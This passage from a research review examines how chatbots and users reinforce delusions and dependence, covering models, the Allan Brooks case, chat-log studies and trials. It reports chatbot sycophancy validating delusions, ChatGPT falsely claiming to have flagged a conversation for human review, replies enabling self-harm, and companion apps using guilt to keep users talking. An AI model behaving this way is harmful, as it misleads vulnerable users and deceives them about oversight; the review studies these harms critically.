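This user isn't perfectly rational, since her belief drifts back to its usual level even when she hears nothing new. The researchers also chose the equation and its settings without data from real users. The model shows how feedback could produce a sudden change from mild doubt to a stable conviction, but it can't be used to estimate how close a real user is to the threshold.

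In both of these models, the bot's tendency to agree stays fixed. A 2026 model by Paul Gallacher lets it change with the user's satisfaction, which then affects both the current reply and how readily the bot agrees later. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), this makes spirals develop faster, and a bot can become sycophantic without starting that way.

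*Teacher Knows It Best* adds a social network in which each person talks to an assistant and is also drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. A few well-connected "teachers" ignore their neighbours and move steadily towards the truth. The simulated network stayed deluded without teachers but eventually recovered with them. Under a fixed budget, a few teachers who learned quickly worked better than many who learned slowly, provided the teachers started out more mistaken than the group was at its tipping point. But the model assumes the teachers will find the truth and never waver, so it doesn't explain where they come from or why people in a delusional spiral would listen to them.

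A misled user can also mislead other people. In Konigsberg's extension, a user talks to a bot for 50 rounds and then to a friend for 10. The friend treats the user's reports as honest evidence. After the user has talked to a fully sycophantic inventing bot, the friend's average belief in the truth is 11.4 percentage points lower than if the bot had been honest. With a factual bot, the difference is 1.6 points.

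At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, an informed user lowers the friend's belief by 9.4 points, almost as much as a naive user (9.8 points), even though informed users hardly ever spiral. Konigsberg concludes that wariness protects the user but not the people she talks to. He attributes this to her moderate, reasonable-sounding bias being harder for a friend to notice than a naive user's wild claims.

The model doesn't support this explanation, because the friend in it trusts all reports equally. A simpler explanation is that the informed user has little to pass on. Ten reports from someone certain of the truth would raise the friend's belief in it from 50% to about 65% on average, while ten from someone undecided would leave it at 50%. Konigsberg compares the friend with one whose companion has usually learned the truth from an honest bot, so a friend who learns nothing looks much like one who has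 been misled. With a naive user and a fully sycophantic bot, some friends move towards the falsehood and others towards the truth, whereas an informed user mostly leaves her friend as uncertain as before. The friend still loses out, but needs a reliable source of information more than protection from the user.

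## Is two-way influence visible in real long conversations?

The Bayesian model shows that a spiral is possible if a user and a chatbot each respond to the other, and records of conversations can show whether they do. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares such a loop to folie à deux, in which two people strengthen each other's delusion. The paper points to users' preference for information that fits their beliefs and their readiness to treat a fluent machine as a person. On the chatbot's side, it points to its sycophancy, its tendency to take on whatever role the conversation suggests, and its confident tone, which has little to do with accuracy.

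The comparison is loose. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that it treats the software as the patient who passes on a delusion. Augustin and colleagues add that a chatbot has no delusion of its own, and use the term as a metaphor. Mehta and colleagues reverse the roles: the user brings the false belief and the chatbot reinforces it. The evidence for a loop doesn't depend on how well the comparison fits.

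### Simulated conversations about a missed lunch

Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea on 300 simulated conversations. Each began with a user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user, with instructions that set the level of paranoia. A second copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They talked for ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

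The researchers then checked whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the next, after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and the speaker's own earlier level. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

The second number can't show whether chatbots influence people, because no people took part. A language model that plays a user continues the text in its context, so it may follow a paranoid reply for the same reasons that a chatbot follows a paranoid user. Unlike a person, it can't sleep on the problem or ask a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. The first number is more informative because it measures how a real model responds to expressed paranoia, but the researchers had told the chatbot what style to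 adopt.

### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot and came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on his full chat history. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

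At the start, each side built on what the other had written. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He wondered whether numbers might change over time. After only 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil", according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). That night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it assured him that he didn't. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time ChatGPT told him the discovery was real.

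Many of the later ideas came from the chatbot. When Brooks asked where else the theory might apply, it suggested cryptography. It told him to warn the authorities and drafted the messages for him. When hardly anyone replied, it said people weren't answering because his findings were too serious. He wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, and it told him that a security agency was now probably watching him. He started scanning the school drop-off line for agents. None of these claims appeared in either side's messages on the first afternoon, so the case looks like joint drift.

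People around Brooks did not reliably correct him. His brother told him he seemed manic, and ChatGPT offered to help him write a more modest version of the story to reassure his brother. But his best friend thought he might be onto something, and other friends got caught up in the excitement. The friends' reactions suggest that people who weren't having a breakdown could also find the story convincing.

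Google's Gemini eventually helped Brooks stop believing in his discovery. Milton reports that Brooks first asked it a leading question, and it replied that if the theory worked he would be an almost unprecedented genius. On 24 May he asked again in neutral terms, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's arguments into the other until ChatGPT conceded.

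Starting a fresh conversation probably helped Brooks as much as switching models did. The New York Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 short excerpts from his ChatGPT transcript and had them write the next reply, and both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Tests that presented delusional claims both within a conversation and on their own found a similar difference. But a new chat isn't enough if the user words the question to invite a yes, as Brooks's first question to Gemini shows.

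ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks after he stopped believing in the discovery. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that it told him it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it could not do. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also ran the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the tools classed 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was.

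Specialists disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use, which he had increased as his stress grew, was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, and the therapist he saw afterwards did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

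Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people interpret the case. But the transcript was written at the time, and it shows who introduced each idea and when. It can't show how those weeks would have gone if the chatbot had told him on the first night that his theory was probably wrong.

### The chat logs of 19 people

Journalists found Brooks because his story was extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group, though its members also had serious problems. The researchers collected logs from 19 people through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation where Brooks now works. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o produced most of the chatbot messages whose source the researchers could identify.

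The researchers created 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a claim that the chatbot was conscious, and had a Gemini model apply them. People checked 560 of the results and agreed with the model 77.9% of the time. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Chatbots gave the user or the conversation grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. Some outcomes were severe, and one participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged it or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%.

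After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send romantic messages.

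Some participants carried the relationship from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot described the result as a form of consciousness that the user had built. Users can therefore continue the two-way influence after a conversation ends, even without a memory profile.

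Moore and colleagues also interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts matched their logs. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, people describe working with a chatbot on a technical project or a sweeping theory, and coming to treat it as an intellectual authority. Some came to believe it was alive, although they hadn't been looking for a relationship. Some contacted outsiders or tried to patent their ideas, as Brooks did. The stories are strikingly similar, but these people were in touch with one another's support networks, and recruitment favoured people who recognised themselves in earlier reports.

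### How long does each influence last?

Mehta and colleagues estimated how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other, using 390,447 messages from the logs of 19 people. Their dataset overlaps almost entirely with this one. A language model labelled a message as delusional if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It gave that label to 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages.

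In the statistical model, a delusional message acts as an impulse that makes later delusional messages more likely, whether from the same party or the other. The impulse decays each time the party it affects takes a turn. For each of the four pathways of influence,

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence one turn ago + new delusional messages)

where λ is the rate of decay. Multiplying the influence by a coefficient, β, gives the change in the log-odds that the next message is delusional. Impulses add up, so a second delusional message that arrives before the first has faded has a larger combined effect.

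The table gives the main estimates. The two odds columns are calculated from them and show the effect of a single delusional message.

| Influence | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | Odds for next message multiplied by | Odds for third message multiplied by | Average effect in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
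| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.39 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates how much the user's influence dominates. In this model, an impulse starts to decay before it has any effect, and the user's influence on the chatbot decays fastest, so most of it has decayed by the chatbot's next reply. The remaining effect is still the largest immediate one. For an average participant, a delusional message after a quiet stretch raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. If the chatbot endorses the delusion, the chance that the user's next message is delusional is about 16%, compared with 10% if it doesn't.

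The user and the chatbot each influence the other only briefly. After one further turn, the user's effect on the chatbot has fallen by 78% and the chatbot's effect on the user by 58%. The chatbot's influence is longer-lasting than the user's, as Mehta and colleagues say, but a single reply still has little direct effect on a user a few messages later. Delusions persist because each party carries on from what it was already saying and because new delusional messages keep arriving.

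The chatbots also had a larger average effect on users than users had on them, 0.38 against 0.24, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This seems to be because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages, 59,822 against 27,677. A single delusional message from a user affected the chatbot nearly twice as much as one from a chatbot affected the user, when the effect is added up over all the messages that follow.

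The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest on average. It multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while users' influence on themselves had an effect that large in fewer than 3% of user messages. The chatbot's influence on itself can also build up over a conversation. One delusional reply raises the estimated chance that the next is delusional from 7% to 17%, so another usually doesn't follow. After ten in a row, the estimated chance is about 77%, even if the user has written nothing delusional in the meantime.

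In these logs, the user tended to cause a sudden rise in delusional replies, and the chatbot's own earlier replies then kept the level high. This self-consistency complicates the usual explanation of delusional spirals as sycophancy, because a chatbot that only echoed its user would return to normal soon after the user did.

### Testing the path from chatbot to user

Experiments had already shown that users change a chatbot's replies, but whether chatbots change what users write was still disputed. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fit the data less well. Its log-likelihood fell from −128,699 to −130,193, a drop far too large to be due to chance if the model's assumptions hold.

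With about 181,000 user messages, the test would detect even a weak influence, so the estimated coefficient is a better measure of the influence's strength than the test result. On average, a delusional reply multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by 1.7, which is moderate for one reply but could matter over thousands of replies.

The test shows only Granger causality, meaning that one side's earlier messages help predict the other's later ones, so a hidden cause that shows up first in the chatbot's messages could produce the same result. Suppose a man becomes more convinced of his theory but at first only hints at it. The chatbot picks up the hint and states the theory outright, and he does the same in his next message. His growing conviction drove both messages, but because the chatbot's came first, it would appear to have influenced his.

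The subject of a conversation could have a similar effect. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing an invented branch of mathematics, most of their messages may count as delusional until one of them changes the subject. Some of what looks like the chatbot's influence on itself may therefore come from staying on a topic that the user also wanted to continue.

The labels are another weakness. When the model labelled a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only 67% of the time, and the raters often disagreed with each other. The statistical analysis treats every label as correct. Random mistakes would probably make the influences look weaker than they are. But the labelling model also read the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the assistant may have made an ambiguous "yes, let's do it" from the user look delusional too. That would make the user and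 the assistant seem to influence each other more than they did.

The model also resets every influence to zero when a new conversation begins. It may underestimate the loop by leaving out what a user remembers, a memory profile stores or someone pastes in from earlier conversations. It counts turns and ignores time, so it treats a reply after a night's sleep the same as one after ten seconds. Because the labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, the analysis can't show whether a user's conviction grew.

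The most important limitation is probably selection. All 19 people had shown signs of delusion, and they or people close to them believed a chatbot had harmed them. Someone who received the same grandiose replies but dismissed them and stopped chatting would not be in the data. The estimates therefore describe influence in conversations that went badly, and probably exaggerate how easily a chatbot sways an ordinary user. The sample of chatbots was also narrow, since most of the known models were GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval*, some newer models mostly abandoned the old pattern when they continued conversations from this kind of log.

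### Do chatbots cause delusions or only shape them?

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and satellites. Radio gave patients something to build an explanation from, but few people would say it caused their illnesses.

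Sceptics think chatbots may play the same part. Mehta and colleagues cite Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, whose 2025 commentary calls AI psychosis "not a new threat", and Amy Orben, who wrote in 2020 about recurring panics over new technology. They also cite a case report by Joseph Pierre and others for the possibility that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Contradicting a person's delusions often doesn't work, so even where a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging them, a sensible reply might have made no difference.

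Heavy use could also be a result of illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* suggests that people who are already vulnerable may turn to chatbots more intensively, which then makes their condition worse. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, has many ideas and wants to talk about them in the middle of the night, when a chatbot is available but friends aren't. A researcher who found more psychosis among heavy users would not know whether the heavy use or the psychosis came first.

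One reply to the sceptics is that a radio broadcast is the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot's next message depends on what the user has just written. A patient listening to the radio in 1940 had to find hidden meanings without help, but a chatbot can suggest them. Augustin and colleagues describe a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

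The model comparison by Mehta and colleagues also counts against the strongest sceptical view, since the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users wrote next. The persuasion experiments count against it too, but they involved mostly healthy people and ordinary false claims, and a delusion by definition resists evidence in a way that a mistaken opinion may not.

Pierre is less sceptical in the case report than its use in this argument suggests. Augustin and colleagues summarise it as the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with AI. The chatbot validated the patient's delusional thinking, and the patient relapsed after returning to it. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which can itself lead to a relapse, so it's unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

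Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. A chatbot might start a delusion in a person who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might worsen one that was already forming. Augustin and colleagues adopt the terms "catalyst" and "amplifier" for these roles and think they may involve different processes. An amplifier acts on known features of psychosis, such as a tendency to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. A catalyst may work more like recruitment into a cult or a conspiracy theory, through social influence and the absence of anyone who disagrees.

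The evidence that chatbots worsen delusions is stronger than the evidence that they start them. Mehta and colleagues point out that odd beliefs are fairly common among healthy people and become a clinical problem when people are preoccupied with them, convinced of them and distressed by them. A chatbot that returns to the same idea for hours could increase preoccupation and conviction even if it didn't introduce the idea. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, a co-author of the study of 19 logs, says she thinks AI can set off a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

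Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. In most cases nobody carried out a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person had a first psychotic episode, an older undiagnosed illness, or a strange belief that fell short of either. Even specialists who knew the details of Brooks's case disagreed.

### The amplification spiral

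Augustin and colleagues propose that a chatbot might worsen or start a delusion through what they call the amplification spiral. The spiral combines linguistic alignment, sycophancy and hyperpersonalised generation, their term for producing new material from the user's own history and ideas.

The receipt example shows why this is distinguished from sycophancy. A merely sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious. This one also supplied details from the man's life, which gave him more to believe. Brooks's chatbot similarly added applications, enemies and a mission to a vague remark about numbers.

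There is separate evidence for each tendency, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis to test. Their hypothesis doesn't include self-consistency as a separate mechanism, although it was the strongest influence that Mehta and colleagues found. A chatbot could stop flattering its user and still extend a false story because its earlier messages had established it.

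The spiral also doesn't explain why most people who use agreeable chatbots don't become deluded. To explain this, Augustin and colleagues point to user risk factors, including loss of sleep, drug use, social isolation, a family history of psychosis and a tendency to regard the chatbot as godlike. These factors come from case reports and expert opinion. Some, such as loss of sleep and isolation, may also result from spending ten hours a day with a chatbot, as Brooks did at his worst, which would make them part of the spiral.

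### How common are delusional spirals?

Nobody knows how many people have experienced a delusional spiral, and published cases give only a minimum. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. By January 2026, Brooks was overseeing a support group of more than 200 people. These counts depend on whether clinicians asked about chatbots and whether families heard of the group.

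The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure isn't an estimate of harm from ChatGPT, because any group that large includes many people with psychotic illnesses who also use it for everyday tasks. It also leaves out people whose false beliefs grow without any sign of an emergency.

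Such a small percentage is also hard to measure. If an automated system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. Outsiders can't check the company's error rate on its own data. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

A study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Augustin and colleagues summarise, measured something closer to a spiral. It looked for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, in severe cases by confirming delusions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were much more common when people discussed their relationships and personal lives. Anthropic researchers also worked on this study, so it has the same drawback of relying on a company's access to its own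 data.

The two rates can't be combined, because OpenAI counted people in a week and the Claude study counted conversations. A low rate per conversation could mean that many users have one worrying exchange and forget it, or that a few have hundreds. The 19 logs are closer to the second pattern. A count of conversations is badly suited to detecting it, because three weeks of discussion about one theory in a single thread counts once, the same as a brief question about a dog's diet.

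## Does repeated use make people dependent on an assistant?

People can become dependent on an assistant even if everything it tells them is true. Researchers seldom observe dependence directly. They more often measure how much people use an assistant, how much they like it or how close they feel to it.

Suppose the schoolteacher talks to her assistant every evening in term time, which is heavy use. She has a preference for it if she would rather tell it about her colleague than tell her sister. She is attached to it if she feels close to it and feels a loss when an update changes how it talks to her. She is dependent on it if she tries to cut down and can't, or if she no longer tells her sister about her life at all. Any one of these four could be true of her without the others.

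| | What it means | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Frequent or long conversations | Chat logs, or a question about how often |
| Preference | Choosing the assistant over an alternative | A choice between an assistant and a person, or between assistants |
| Emotional attachment | A felt bond with the assistant | Ratings of closeness, or distress at losing it |
| Dependence | Reliance that is hard to reduce or displaces judgement or human support | Questions about lost control, withdrawal, sleep and neglected tasks |

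Heavy use is a poor guide to dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Companies can also increase use by making it awkward to leave. The same paper describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, when people said goodbye. These replies kept people in the conversation for longer, but that is little evidence that they couldn't have done without it.

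Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires adapted from work on gaming and internet addiction. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) used a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, trouble controlling use, lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding use from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Critics cited in the paper argue that intensive use isn't a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to daily life.

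People can grow more attached to an assistant without becoming more dependent on it. In a five-week experiment in 2024, Mohit Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day with an assistant on personal matters, such as managing stress or talking through a struggle. Another 60 carried on as usual. Attachment rose among those with the daily task, but neither group reported more dependence.

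### A month of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied 981 adults who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

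The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Because the extra use wasn't assigned, this result doesn't show that it caused the worse outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how the month would have gone without it.

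In August 2026, Shi, Fang and colleagues published a second analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. It used participants' answers to a survey question, asked at the start and end of the trial, about whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person or both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose a chatbot, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 | Day 28 |
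|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Four weeks of non-personal conversations hardly changed whom people preferred to confide in, so daily use alone doesn't explain the shift toward chatbots. Personal conversations did change that preference, but they had no detectable effect on dependence or loneliness. After a month of them, far more people would still choose to confide in a person than in a chatbot.

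The table should be read with caution because the groups already differed on day 1, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen a chatbot. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the others missed tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

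Participants whose chat logs showed ChatGPT validating their feelings more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their initial choice. The odds nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in validation, and rose almost as much when participants shared more of their problems. These results fit a loop in which sharing problems brings sympathy, which encourages more sharing. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people who were already warming to ChatGPT told it more and so received more sympathy.

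### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's agreement changes how people feel about their friends and family. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either used no assistant or discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

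People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small (d = 0.20) but statistically reliable. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but they became more inclined to seek advice from the assistant. Their preference for close friends and family over the assistant was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's.

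Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant raised the standard by which people judged everyone else. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Feeling understood by other people hadn't fallen significantly, so the gap narrowed mainly because the assistant scored higher. An earlier experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough.

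The researchers registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The comparison is also only between two assistants. The group without an assistant completed the first and last surveys but not the weekly ones, so there is no matching record of how satisfied people would have been without an assistant.

A more important limit for studying mutual adaptation is that the system reset the chat history after every conversation, so the assistant could respond to what someone had written that day but remembered nothing from earlier sessions. Any change that built up over the three weeks therefore happened in the user. People reported feeling more understood as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic assistant. They may have worked out what to tell it, or come to trust it. The trial shows that a fixed style of reply can influence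 people over weeks, but it didn't test whether an assistant with a memory profile would have a stronger effect.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The study measured preference after three exchanges with each assistant, not dependence. Cheng and colleagues claim in their title that sycophancy "promotes dependence", but they too measured something else, namely trust and willingness to use the assistant again.

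### Following users for a year

Trials that last a few weeks could miss a habit that takes months to form. Suh and colleagues therefore surveyed the participants in the 2024 experiment again a year later, and 114 of the original 149 responded. The group that had spent five weeks discussing personal matters with an assistant no longer differed reliably from the other group in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. This is mildly reassuring, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

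Problematic use was rare, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier tended to score higher, whether they wanted company, escape, entertainment or practical help. Loneliness in 2024 was almost unrelated to problematic use in 2025 (r = 0.03), but people with higher problematic-use scores in 2025 tended to be lonelier that year (r = 0.29). Older participants scored higher than younger ones, contrary to the usual view of who is at risk.

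Suh and colleagues conclude that people's purpose in using AI matters more than how often they use it. Problematic use correlated at 0.69 with using AI for emotional purposes and at 0.44 with frequency. Part of this difference may come from overlapping questions, which can make two measures correlate even if neither behavior causes the other. The measure of emotional purpose covered using AI "to manage my feelings" or to overcome difficulties, and the problematic-use scale also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

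The scale also leaves out the two items closest to the meaning of dependence, which are anxiety when a person can't get access and failed attempts to cut down. Suh and colleagues dropped them because a separate dependence questionnaire in the survey already covered them. Their main outcome therefore measures absorption and disruption better than it measures whether people could stop. Their advice to watch for a "drift" towards emotional use is reasonable, but they measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so the study didn't observe anyone drifting.

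In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to invented characters, mainly for company or role-play. The researchers reached 439 of these users again about a year later. People who had talked to the characters intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later, and to tell them more about themselves. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether by then.

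Greater use at follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues call this social displacement and say that it mainly explains the link between sustained use and lower well-being. But by their estimates for intensity of use, it accounts for less than a third of a weak association. The path through in-person contact was about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of use, and the remaining direct association was −0.06, though not statistically significant.

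Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at follow-up, in the same survey as chatbot use, so the study cannot show which changed first. Someone who moves to a new city, for example, may see fewer friends, feel worse and then talk to a chatbot more. Lonely people also seek these products out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a study in which 90% of students using a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. In addition, 62.9% of Zhang and colleagues' original sample never returned. The most intensive users were less likely to return, so the study may have lost some of the people most relevant to dependence. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the missing people.

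Neither study can show that use caused the problems. To tell whether use leads to the problems or the problems lead to use, researchers would need to survey the same people at least three times, measuring use, loneliness, contact with people and loss of control each time. They could then check whether a person's use rises before or after their contact with friends falls. Random assignment would be better, but few people would let a researcher decide for a year whom they confide in.

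### The path-dependence argument

Path dependence means that early choices redirect later ones and make it harder to switch back. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path dependent and often begins by accident. Around 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants involve emotional support, and many of these begin as something else. For example, a schoolteacher opens her assistant to draft an email about photocopying and adds that she has had enough. The reply is kinder than she expected, so she starts to think of the assistant as something she can talk to and tells it more next time.

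In this argument, the assistant is an easier choice than the user's sister each time, because it is available at midnight and never has a bad day of its own. As the sister hears less, she knows less of the story, which makes the next phone call harder to begin. A company that profits from return visits has a reason to make the assistant warmer, and a memory profile reduces how much the user has to explain. Nobody chose the outcome, but each step makes the next one more likely.

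Experimental evidence supports the part about preferences. In two experiments in the August paper, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a strong emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes, often not the one that person wanted. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

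Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that exposure to AI shifts people's preferences towards AI. We can calculate from the group sizes in the paper how many people had wanted an AI beforehand, and that number changes the interpretation of the result.

| Partner in the experiment | Wanted an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

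Talking to an AI raised the share of people who wanted an AI by 2.4 percentage points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by 16.7 points. Most of the difference therefore came from people who found a human listener better than they had feared, rating their partners as much less judgemental than they had expected strangers to be. The two questions differed slightly in wording, and people who already wanted an AI could not shift further towards one. Even so, the experiment shows that a short conversation with a person can draw people back to human listeners.

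These figures can also show how a preference might develop over many conversations. Suppose that each choice depends only on the last conversation, with the percentages from the experiment. If x is the share of conversations that go to an AI, the next share is

0.701x + 0.455(1 − x)

The share of people who want an AI settles at about 60%, whatever the starting point, because people keep moving in both directions. Suppose that half the time when someone wants a person, nobody is free and they talk to an AI instead. The share who want an AI then settles only a little higher, at 66%, but 83% of conversations go to an AI. In this example, availability changes people's behaviour far more than preference does. Real choices surely depend on more than one conversation, and on friends more than on strangers, so the numbers are only an illustration.

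The example also shows gaps in the evidence. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose and acknowledge that they didn't track whom people actually turned to. None of these studies measured how hard it is to switch back, which is the part of path dependence that would turn a preference into dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others, but someone can spend an evening with her sister without mentioning what is troubling her.

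A mutual adaptation loop would arise if telling the assistant more made its replies suit the teacher better, and the better replies led her to tell it still more. Path dependence doesn't require such a loop, but memory makes one possible. To test for the loop, researchers would have to vary memory over several weeks and record whom people confide in, and none of these trials did so.

### Who treats an assistant as having a mind?

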